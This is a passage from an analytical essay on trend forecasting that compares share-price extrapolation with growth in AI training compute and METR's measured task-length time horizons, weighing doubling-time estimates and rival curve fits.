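The main difference between shares and chips is that a share's price jumps as soon as investors agree that it will grow faster than usual. Suppose that investors are content with 7% a year and that a share costs $100. If they then learn that it will be worth $120 in a year, they will buy now and push the price up to about $112, which leaves only the ordinary 7% growth to come.

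A share's price path consists of the return that investors require for holding it and the effect of unexpected news. The required return is modest and the news is unpredictable by definition, so the price follows a random walk with a small drift. No share's price could rise predictably by 36% a year for long.

Memory chips got 36% cheaper per year for decades, and everyone in the industry knew it. A buyer who expects chips to cost half as much in two years can't buy them at that price today, because engineers still have to do the work. The expectation may even have kept progress steady, as with Moore's law. So share prices are unpredictable partly because people forecast them, and that unpredictability doesn't carry over to technologies.

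How long must a forecaster wait before a trend stands out from the noise? Let μ again be the average yearly growth and σ the typical yearly shock, both in natural logarithms. After τ years the trend has moved it by μτ, and independent shocks have typically moved it by σ√τ. The two are equal when

τ = (σ/μ)²

For shares with a drift of 6.5% and noise of 18%, this gives (0.18/0.065)², or about 7.7 years. McQuarrie's figures give 8.5 years for the twentieth century and about five years for the calmer nineteenth.

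The table compares shares with two of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. The last column gives the chance that each quantity will have moved against its trend after ten years, assuming the trend continues and its rate is known. For the technologies, this chance includes Farmer and Lafond's correction for shocks that carry over from one year to the next.

| Series | Drift per year | Noise per year | Years until drift equals noise | Chance of moving the wrong way in ten years |
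|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | 0.065 | 0.18 | 7.7 | 13% |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 6% |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.7 | 0.3% |

Memory chip prices are about twice as noisy as shares, and a ten-year forecast of them is typically off by a factor of 6.5, compared with about 1.8 for shares. The share forecast is therefore more reliable for someone who needs a number to within a factor of two. The chip forecast is still useful because chips improve so quickly that it gets the direction right. The share forecast is less useful to a saver who wants to know whether shares will beat a bank account by two or three percentage points a year, because the noise easily hides a difference of that size.

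Stock prices are noisy from week to week. Xinhua reports that the Nikkei rose by nearly 4,600 points, or about 8%, in the six trading days to 3 December 2026. That is as much as it has grown in an average year since 1949. The next day it fell by 2.7%.

Even with 126 years of data, noise of 18% leaves the average yearly growth uncertain by 1.6 percentage points (0.18/√126), a quarter of the drift. With ten years, the uncertainty is 5.7 points, so a decade of share prices contains almost no information about the trend.

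The model in the table also makes shares look safer than they are. With a drift of 6.5% and noise of 18%, the model gives a 2.4% chance of a loss over 30 years, a fifth of the chance that Anarkulova and her colleagues found across 39 countries. Its drift comes from the United States, and investors in most other countries earned less.

### Accelerating prices and a singularity in the Dow

*Singularity or Bust*, a Foresight Institute blog post about whether technological growth will accelerate, states that faster-than-exponential growth in financial markets usually means a bubble. Rising prices attract buyers, who push prices higher and attract more buyers, until no new ones are left. The post raises the question of whether acceleration in AI, if it appears, would be of this kind or another.

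The Nikkei fits this description. It rose by about 36% a year in 1988 and 1989, more than twice its long-run rate, and by August 1992 it had lost 64% of its value. But people remember crashes more readily than booms that ended quietly. Goetzmann (2015) counted both in *Bubble Investing*, using a database of more than 40 markets since 1900. Markets at least doubled within three years on 460 occasions. Five years later, 10.4% of them stood at less than half their value at the end of the boom, compared with 6.3% of markets in general. About twice as many had doubled again as had fallen by half.

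Fast growth therefore raises the risk of a crash without making one likely. The count does not fully address the Foresight post, because a market can double in three years at a steady pace. Goetzmann also measured markets mostly in dollars and at yearly intervals, so the crashes he counts are large and lasting.

Some physicists have tried to make forecasts from acceleration itself. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, applied the idea behind von Foerster's doomsday equation to share prices. Their longest series was the Dow Jones index of large US companies, extended back to 1790 with estimates for the years before 1896. On a logarithmic scale it curved upward, as did the other indices they tried. They fitted a curve whose growth rate becomes infinite at a final date, although the index itself stays finite. Waves around the curve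 get shorter as that date approaches.

The best fit put the Dow's final date in 2053, and a similar curve gave 2056 for world population. Johansen and Sornette found it remarkable that the dates for such different quantities agreed, and gave a common date of 2052, plus or minus ten years.

They had a lot of freedom in reaching that agreement. When they left out the waves, the same data gave 2068 for the Dow and 2078 for population. When they included them, the computer found many curves that fitted the Dow about equally well, and they discarded most of these because the parameters were outside a chosen range. They took the allowed range for the waves' frequency, for example, from their earlier work on market crashes. They then noted that the Dow's frequency closely matched population's, but they had already discarded fits with very different frequencies.

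Their curve also implied that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. They advised taking such numbers with a "hand-full of salt", but added that the numbers were close to the predictions of several popular books of the time, one of which had the Dow at 100,000 in 2020.

The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so it passed through the predicted range three to four years late. It ended 2025 at about 48,000. To reach 100,000 during 2026, it would have had to more than double, which it had never done in a calendar year.

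A plain exponential did much better. The Dow rose from 66 to 11,497 over the twentieth century, or 5.3% a year, and extending that rate gives 44,000 for the end of 2025, which is 8% too low. The accelerating extrapolation failed, as it did for computing power and world population, because it continued a rise in the growth rate. The timing was also similar to Kurzweil's, as Johansen and Sornette's data on the Dow end in December 1999, after one of the best decades in the index's history and three months before technology shares began to collapse.

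They had already allowed for a slowdown. In their view, the singularity represents a change of regime, and friction slows growth below the curve as the date approaches, as it had already done for population. This is reasonable for a physical system with known friction. For share prices, it means that growth on the curve and growth below it both support the theory, so only the dated index levels could count against it.

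### Real growth along an uncertain path

Defenders of trend forecasts can accept most of this and still deny that the comparison is a reason for scepticism. Share prices have grown enormously over the long run because companies earn profits, and those profits grow as the economy expands. Even the Nikkei, which spent 34 years below an earlier peak, rose 340-fold between May 1949 and December 2026, or 7.8% a year before inflation. A prediction in 1949 that Japanese shares would be worth many times more in 75 years would have been right.

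McQuarrie agrees that holding shares for a long time has often been profitable. By his figures, $10,000 in US shares at the end of 1922 grew to almost $340,000 by 1958, despite the crash of 1929. He objects only to treating that outcome as guaranteed. To show that it isn't, he listed periods of 20 years or more in which investors in other countries lost money, and he says openly that he "cherry-picked" each one. For Britain he chose the worst of 281 possible 20-year periods. His list can refute the claim that shares never lose money over 20 years, but not the claim that they usually gain.

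The reply is right about direction, but it gives up the precision that makes a straight line persuasive. With a drift of 6.5% and noise of 18%, the central forecast for one dollar after 30 years is about $7, and the 95% range runs from $1 to $49. Even a forecast that ends up close can be far off along the way. The line that came within 8% of the Dow in 2025 was almost three times too high in March 2009.

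People who know where past growth came from can also make better forecasts than they would by extending the trend. Arnott found that most of the return on US shares since 1982 came from investors paying more for each dollar of dividends. Prices can't keep rising faster than dividends forever, so a line fitted to those four decades extends a gain that has to stop. Paul Marsh, who has spent decades compiling the returns in the yearbook with Dimson and Staunton, told Investment Officer that compounding will still work, but more slowly than it did for the generation that invested over the past fifty years.

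## The computing power used to train AI models

The computing power used to train AI models depends mostly on how much companies choose to spend, so forecasters can study the cause of its growth more directly than they can for share prices, which depend heavily on unforeseeable news. Developers train a model by running it on examples or simulated games and repeatedly adjusting it. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute. Researchers have reported doubling times for training compute from 3.4 months to more than two years.

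### OpenAI's fifteen systems

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The original text, which AI Impacts quotes, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months for Moore's law, a figure Moore denied giving. OpenAI later changed the Moore's law figure to two years.

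The chart shows 15 systems that were "relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough detail for an estimate. The starting point is AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012 that trained on two gaming cards for five or six days. Each card could perform 1.58 trillion operations per second, and OpenAI assumed that they ran at a third of that speed:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² per second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

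Counting the operations from the network's design gave almost the same answer. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with a rise of 5.5 orders of magnitude.

The largest system was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go. The laboratory DeepMind announced it in October 2017. It used about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, 300,000 times as many as AlexNet. That is 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months, so these two systems alone give the same rate as the fitted line.

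The selection rule left room for judgement. The chart includes DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, although it used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute. It leaves out the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, which OpenAI listed separately among results that needed only modest compute. A chart of frontier systems could reasonably leave out the Transformer, but the same rule would exclude DQN. Including DQN near the start and leaving out the Transformer near the end both made the fitted line steeper.

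### The stall after AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. The line implied about nine doublings over that period, a 500- to 600-fold increase. According to Epoch AI, training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations, only about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Even if that estimate was wrong by a factor of three, the increase was at most sixfold.

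The line was therefore nearly 300 times too high, putting the largest run of May 2020 at about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The first model to exceed that in Epoch AI's list of the largest models is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

This comparison exaggerates the stall, because AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than was usual at the time. It and its sister system, AlphaGo Master, used more than ten times as much as any earlier model, according to Epoch AI's review of large models, and nothing similar followed until 2020. Most of their compute went into simulating games. The table shows how the growth rate up to GPT-3 changes with the starting system. The figures for the translation system and AlphaGo Zero come from OpenAI, and the others from Epoch AI.

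| Starting system | Date | Operations | Doubling time from there to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 8 months |
| Google's automated network design | November 2016 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 6 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 31 months |
| RoBERTa (language) | July 2019 | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 2 months |
| OpenAI Five (video game) | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² | 3 months |

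The two systems from 2016 are the fairest starting points, since they were near the frontier without being far ahead of it. Growth measured from them continued at about half the speed that OpenAI had reported. The earlier growth really was that fast, though, even without AlphaGo Zero. Compute doubled every three and a half months from AlexNet to Google's translation system.

Epoch's tentative explanation is that researchers before 2018 started out using far less hardware than they could have, then quickly added more when larger models worked better. OpenAI's history of the period fits this, since most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics processors. Moving from a few processors to a large cluster gave a one-time boost.

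### A larger set of models

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the series with 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn, have reported experimental results, advance the state of the art, and meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or historical significance. Models from 2020 onward were too new to judge this way, so the team chose them subjectively.

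They found a doubling time of about 21 months before 2010 and 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. Other choices gave other rates:

| Models included | Number | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months |
| All, in OpenAI's period | 31 | 2012–2017 | 3.7 months |
| All, after OpenAI's period | 62 | 2017–2022 | 4.5 months |
| All | 79 | 2016–2022 | 6.7 months |
| All but the largest | 60 | 2016–2022 | 5.9 months |
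| Only the largest | 19 | 2016–2022 | 10.7 months |

With twice as many models from the same years, the doubling time was still close to 3.4 months (second row), so OpenAI's choice of systems had little effect on the estimate. The short period it studied had a much larger effect.

Growth looks faster both before and after December 2017 than over the two periods together, because the fitted lines don't meet. The line for the first period ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the line for the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. This drop cancels more than four doublings, and a forecaster who looked at either period alone would have missed it.

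To explain the drop, Sevilla and colleagues propose that companies started a separate trend of very large models in late 2015, beginning with an early version of AlphaGo. They first picked out these models by eye, then found a cut-off that reproduced their choice: 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. Lowering the cut-off to 0.54 adds 12 models to the large group but only lengthens its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The decision to split the models has a larger effect. Over five years, the rate for the largest models implies growth of about 50-fold, while the rate for all models since 2016 implies about 500-fold. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

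They also removed a few models that used unusually little compute, at least two standard deviations below the average for their time. Many of these played games that were newer to AI research, such as poker and hide-and-seek. Such systems were mostly recent, so removing them probably made growth look slightly faster.

Another option is to keep only the models that set a record. The compute used to train these models doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With those two included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in the paper's table but about a year in its text. Sevilla's team warns against relying on records because outliers dominate them. The team also cites a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which compared the record-holders of 2017 and 2020 and concluded that compute was taking more than two years to double.

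In all of these analyses, training compute grew enormously, and nearly all the rates in the table are at least twice as fast as Moore's law. But small differences in doubling time greatly change a forecast. Five years of doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, compared with 1,700 for doubling every 5.6 months.

### Recent estimates and missing data

The collection that Sevilla and colleagues began is now Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models. In May 2024, Epoch used compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010 and estimated that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year. The rate was 5.3-fold for models that were among the ten largest when released. Epoch had switched to this definition of the frontier because it was less sensitive to outliers. Sevilla's older definition would have given 3.7-fold on the same data. The compute used to train notable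 language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, but these models had started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields.

Epoch also asked what someone could have predicted using only data from before GPT-3. In those data, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models. Extending these rates from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, gives forecasts of 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the first forecast was about three times too low and the second about three times too high. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given a forecast 13 times too high, even starting from GPT-3.

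Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth means doubling every 5.2 months. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) finds a slower rate of 3.5-fold a year by fitting a line to twelve chosen models, from AlexNet to an estimate for 2026. Using only the first and last points would give nearly fivefold.

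The data behind such estimates have become worse because the leading companies seldom publish training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists it among the subjects developers disclose least about, and their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Epoch's 2025 list has 33 models that it believes used at least 10²⁵ operations, but it labels only nine of the estimates high-precision. None of those nine models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

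For many of the others, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch estimated compute from test scores, based on how scores rise with compute in models whose compute is known. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. The method can also overestimate compute for models with better training techniques, because those raise scores too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly warns that assumptions about other trends, such as efficiency gains, may have influenced recent estimates.

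Errors of this size have little effect on the estimated growth rate over a long period. If the last estimate in a six-year series is wrong by a factor of three, growth of fivefold a year would appear as 4.2-fold or sixfold, depending on the direction of the error. Over two years, the same error would make it appear as 2.9-fold or 8.7-fold. Epoch's own 90% range for annual growth from February 2022 to May 2024 was even wider, from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

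It is therefore hard to tell whether growth has slowed recently. An Epoch summary that includes data from July 2026 still lists xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If growth had continued at fivefold a year, someone should have completed a run about ten times larger by December 2026. Companies may have done so without publishing the figure, or growth may have slowed. The size of even xAI's runs is uncertain. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports estimates from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations.

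### Growth from spending and growth from better chips

Training compute can grow because companies spend more or because each dollar buys more computation. Multiplying the two rates gives the total. According to Epoch's November 2026 figures, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and AI chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

On a logarithmic scale, increased spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and its share was similar earlier. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of final training runs rose about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) between 2009 and 2022, while compute grew about 4.4-fold a year.

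The stall after 2017 shows how much the trend depends on spending. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and calculated that OpenAI's trend required the largest experiment's cost to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the largest run would have cost between $700 million and $2.3 billion by the time of GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3. No company spent as much as the trend required, so the forecast would have failed even without a technical limit.

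If spending on the largest runs stopped growing now, better chips alone would double training compute about every 21 months, almost the same rate that Sevilla's team found before 2010. Part of the past gain in computing per dollar came from lower numerical precision, which cannot go much lower.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that covers research and serving customers as well as training. But if costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 trillion in five and a half years, roughly what Epoch AI says the world now invests in AI infrastructure each year.

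The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of each year's new capacity doubles every year, and a share of 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years. The leading laboratories can increase their training compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. After that, chip production would have to grow faster for training compute to keep its pace.

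Epoch AI finds that the largest training runs have also become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because companies would gain more by waiting for better chips and methods. At the current pace, runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the computing power used in training would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

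*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* presents three scenarios for the largest training run in 2035, and the highest uses more than 10,000 times as much computing power as the lowest. To reach the highest from the paper's 2026 estimate, computing power would have to grow tenfold every year, the rate OpenAI reported in 2018. Even the lowest would require 3.5-fold growth every year. If chips keep improving at their present pace, the largest run in the lowest scenario would still cost about 2,000 times as much in 2035 as the largest run today.

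## The length of tasks that AI models can complete

Training compute is an input, so its growth doesn't show how much more a model can do. METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do by giving them tasks that it has also timed people on. In March 2025 it reported that the length of the tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months.

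If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows elevenfold in two years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows a hundredfold. Starting from one day's work, models would progress to about two weeks' work at the slower rate and nearly five months' work at the faster one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests AI models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a second to about 30 hours, and a program can mark them. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, using software tools.

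Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where METR chooses h and β to match that model's record. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the model's time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

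GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) also reports that METR expected it to succeed 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8, so the curve predicts success on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

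A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often take it to be how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knew the code would be faster.

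### How the doubling time changed

The original line fitted very well, with an R² of 0.98. The horizons spanned about four orders of magnitude, so by the formula in the first section, a typical model's horizon was above or below the line by a factor of about 1.5, equivalent to the model being four months early or late.

In January 2026, METR replaced its set of tasks with a larger one. The table uses the doubling times in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which compares the two sets.

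| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Old | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | Old | 165 days | 21-fold |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | Old | 109 days | 105-fold |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 days | 300-fold |

Moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 has the largest effect. One reason to treat the recent period separately is that in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering. But a line fitted to one or two years of models is unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Five months later, METR's fits for the period since 2024 gave 109 and 89 days, because newer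 models had made the line steeper and METR had remeasured some older ones.

The new tasks also made growth look faster, because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of changing the tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them.

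*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the update of 20 November 2026. It estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. This is between January's two estimates for recent models, which used the tasks that were new then (2.9 months since 2024 and 4.3 since 2023). The result supports the faster rate but doesn't show that growth has sped up again.

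### Which models and tasks METR includes

METR doesn't test every leading model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon, explaining that it had limited staff and gave priority to models that raised safety questions. The trend line tracks only record-setting models, so an omission matters only if the missing model would have set a record, in which case the line shows progress later than it happened.

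The long-run line also joins points measured in different ways. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 still have their original values.

The choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. The January set had only 228 tasks, and a model's horizon depends heavily on the few near the limit of what it can do. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, says that the team mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and acknowledges that this could bias the selection. If it leads the team to skip long tasks that look hopeless for any model, the long tasks in the set will be easier than typical long tasks, and estimates of recent horizons will be too high.

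### How few long tasks have measured times

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more. Researchers estimated the length of the others. A METR research note from March 2026 finds these estimates very noisy, with about 80% within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts are not much better, with 80% within a factor of three.

Such errors have little effect on the long-run doubling time. If every task took half as long as METR estimates, all the horizons would fall by half and the slope would stay the same. An error that affects only the longest tasks would change the slope, but horizons have doubled at least 13 times since 2019, so halving the latest one would remove one doubling and lengthen the doubling time by about 8%.

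The same error matters much more for recent growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released a little under a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 3.2 months. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR estimates, Opus 4.6's horizon was six hours and the doubling time was 4.4 months. The author writing for METR concedes that wrong estimates for the long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025, a point that came from a colleague, Tom Cunningham.

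*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, also found that the doubling time was more robust than the horizons themselves. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and growth has been faster than METR reports.

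### METR's own checks on one model

METR's research note also shows how much different choices would change the horizon of Opus 4.6, which was the longest of any model at the time. The table applies these figures to METR's main estimate.

| Change to the analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours (95% range 5.3 to 66) |
| Cap all task lengths at eight hours | 10 to 11 hours |
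| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | About 8 hours (possibly 5 to 12) |
| Use other reasonable curves | As low as 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |

In the third row, extra successes lower the model's horizon, which looks paradoxical. This happens because Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them flattens the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply.

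The drop in the last row comes mostly from a handful of public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

All of these changes lower the estimate, so the true horizon was probably below 12 hours. METR had already found one mistake of this kind in its own code, and correcting it in March 2026 cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. But the evidence still supports fast recent growth. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was an hour and Opus 4.6's was 7.2 hours, the horizon doubled every four months. Even if Opus 4.6's was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's range, it doubled every 4.7 months.

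By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure what new models could do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### How forecasts from the line turned out

If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have been about three hours in February 2026. The measured horizon was four times higher, and even the low end of its range was well above the forecast. The forecast was this far off even though the trend had fit six years of data almost perfectly.

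According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report noted that horizons might have been doubling faster since 2024, every three to five months, but it based this on only six models. That rate gives 5 to 14 hours for February 2026, a range that includes 12 hours.

Forecasters who knew about the speed-up still guessed too low. Cotra (2026) describes one such forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 to allow for faster growth, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, the slow rate, it would still reach about 32 hours by December 2026. If it doubled every 3.6 months,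 it would reach about 80.

Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and gives more weight to the individual results. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that, of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been quickly raising the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that this share can't keep rising. The argument is plausible because the growth of training compute before 2018 got a similar one-time boost. The November 2026 update shows no sign that the slowdown has begun.

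### Whether the method produces the line

A sceptic could argue that the straight line follows almost automatically from the method. METR's tasks range from one second to about 30 hours, a span of 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, a model would gain one doubling for every extra 6% of the tasks it solved. Converting scores into hours would then turn steady gains in the score, which many benchmarks show, into exponential growth.

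In a related argument, a task has n steps and a model fails at each with a small probability e. The model completes the whole task half the time when n is about 0.69/e. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task it can do, and if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially.

Both arguments explain why a time horizon would grow exponentially rather than by a fixed number of minutes each year. They don't guarantee that it grows at all, because test scores can stall and error rates can stop falling. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that METR calculates every horizon without using the models' release dates. If successive models had been equally good, this method would have produced a flat line. Nguyen and Fithian therefore call the exponential growth "entirely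 empirical" and do not dispute it.

They do dispute that every doubling means the same amount of progress. They used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, and compared difficulty with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

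This probably explains part of the speed-up in 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour in early 2025, so the leading models crossed the flat stretch between those dates. But horizons grew at least as fast over the following year, from one hour to 12, and all of that growth was above the flat stretch, where length and difficulty rise together.

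### An S-curve with its turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data fit a slowdown as well as they fit exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that its turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 92% lower than that of METR's line.

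That comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in units of time, whereas METR had fitted its line to logarithms. An error of ten minutes counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was a second or two, as for a model with a horizon of three hours. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the line has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it with a rigorous one.

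Their curve still implies a forecast that can be checked against later models. A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. By METR's original figures, the best model had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and 109 minutes in July, so a turning point in June implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and even the low end of its range is well above that ceiling. METR warns that with this kind of fit, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

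Ge and colleagues also offer a more elaborate model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for its reasoning, to get its horizon. The curve for basic abilities began to flatten in November 2024, and the one for reasoning was due to do so in June 2026. The combined curve tracks METR's line until about July 2026 and then levels off. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the November update found some abilities still improving exponentially. That is evidence against a plateau last summer, although it comes from a new set of tasks. It is harder to refute the argument behind the two curves, that each source of progress runs out and exponential growth lasts only while new ones keep arriving, and past horizons can't show whether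 they will.

### Four curves that agree about the past

The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a stronger case for uncertainty. It fits four curves to the results of the January 2026 tasks, using a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. One curve is exponential, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. Two others, a quadratic and a power law, allow superexponential growth, and the fourth levels off. All four fit about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% ranges.

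| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

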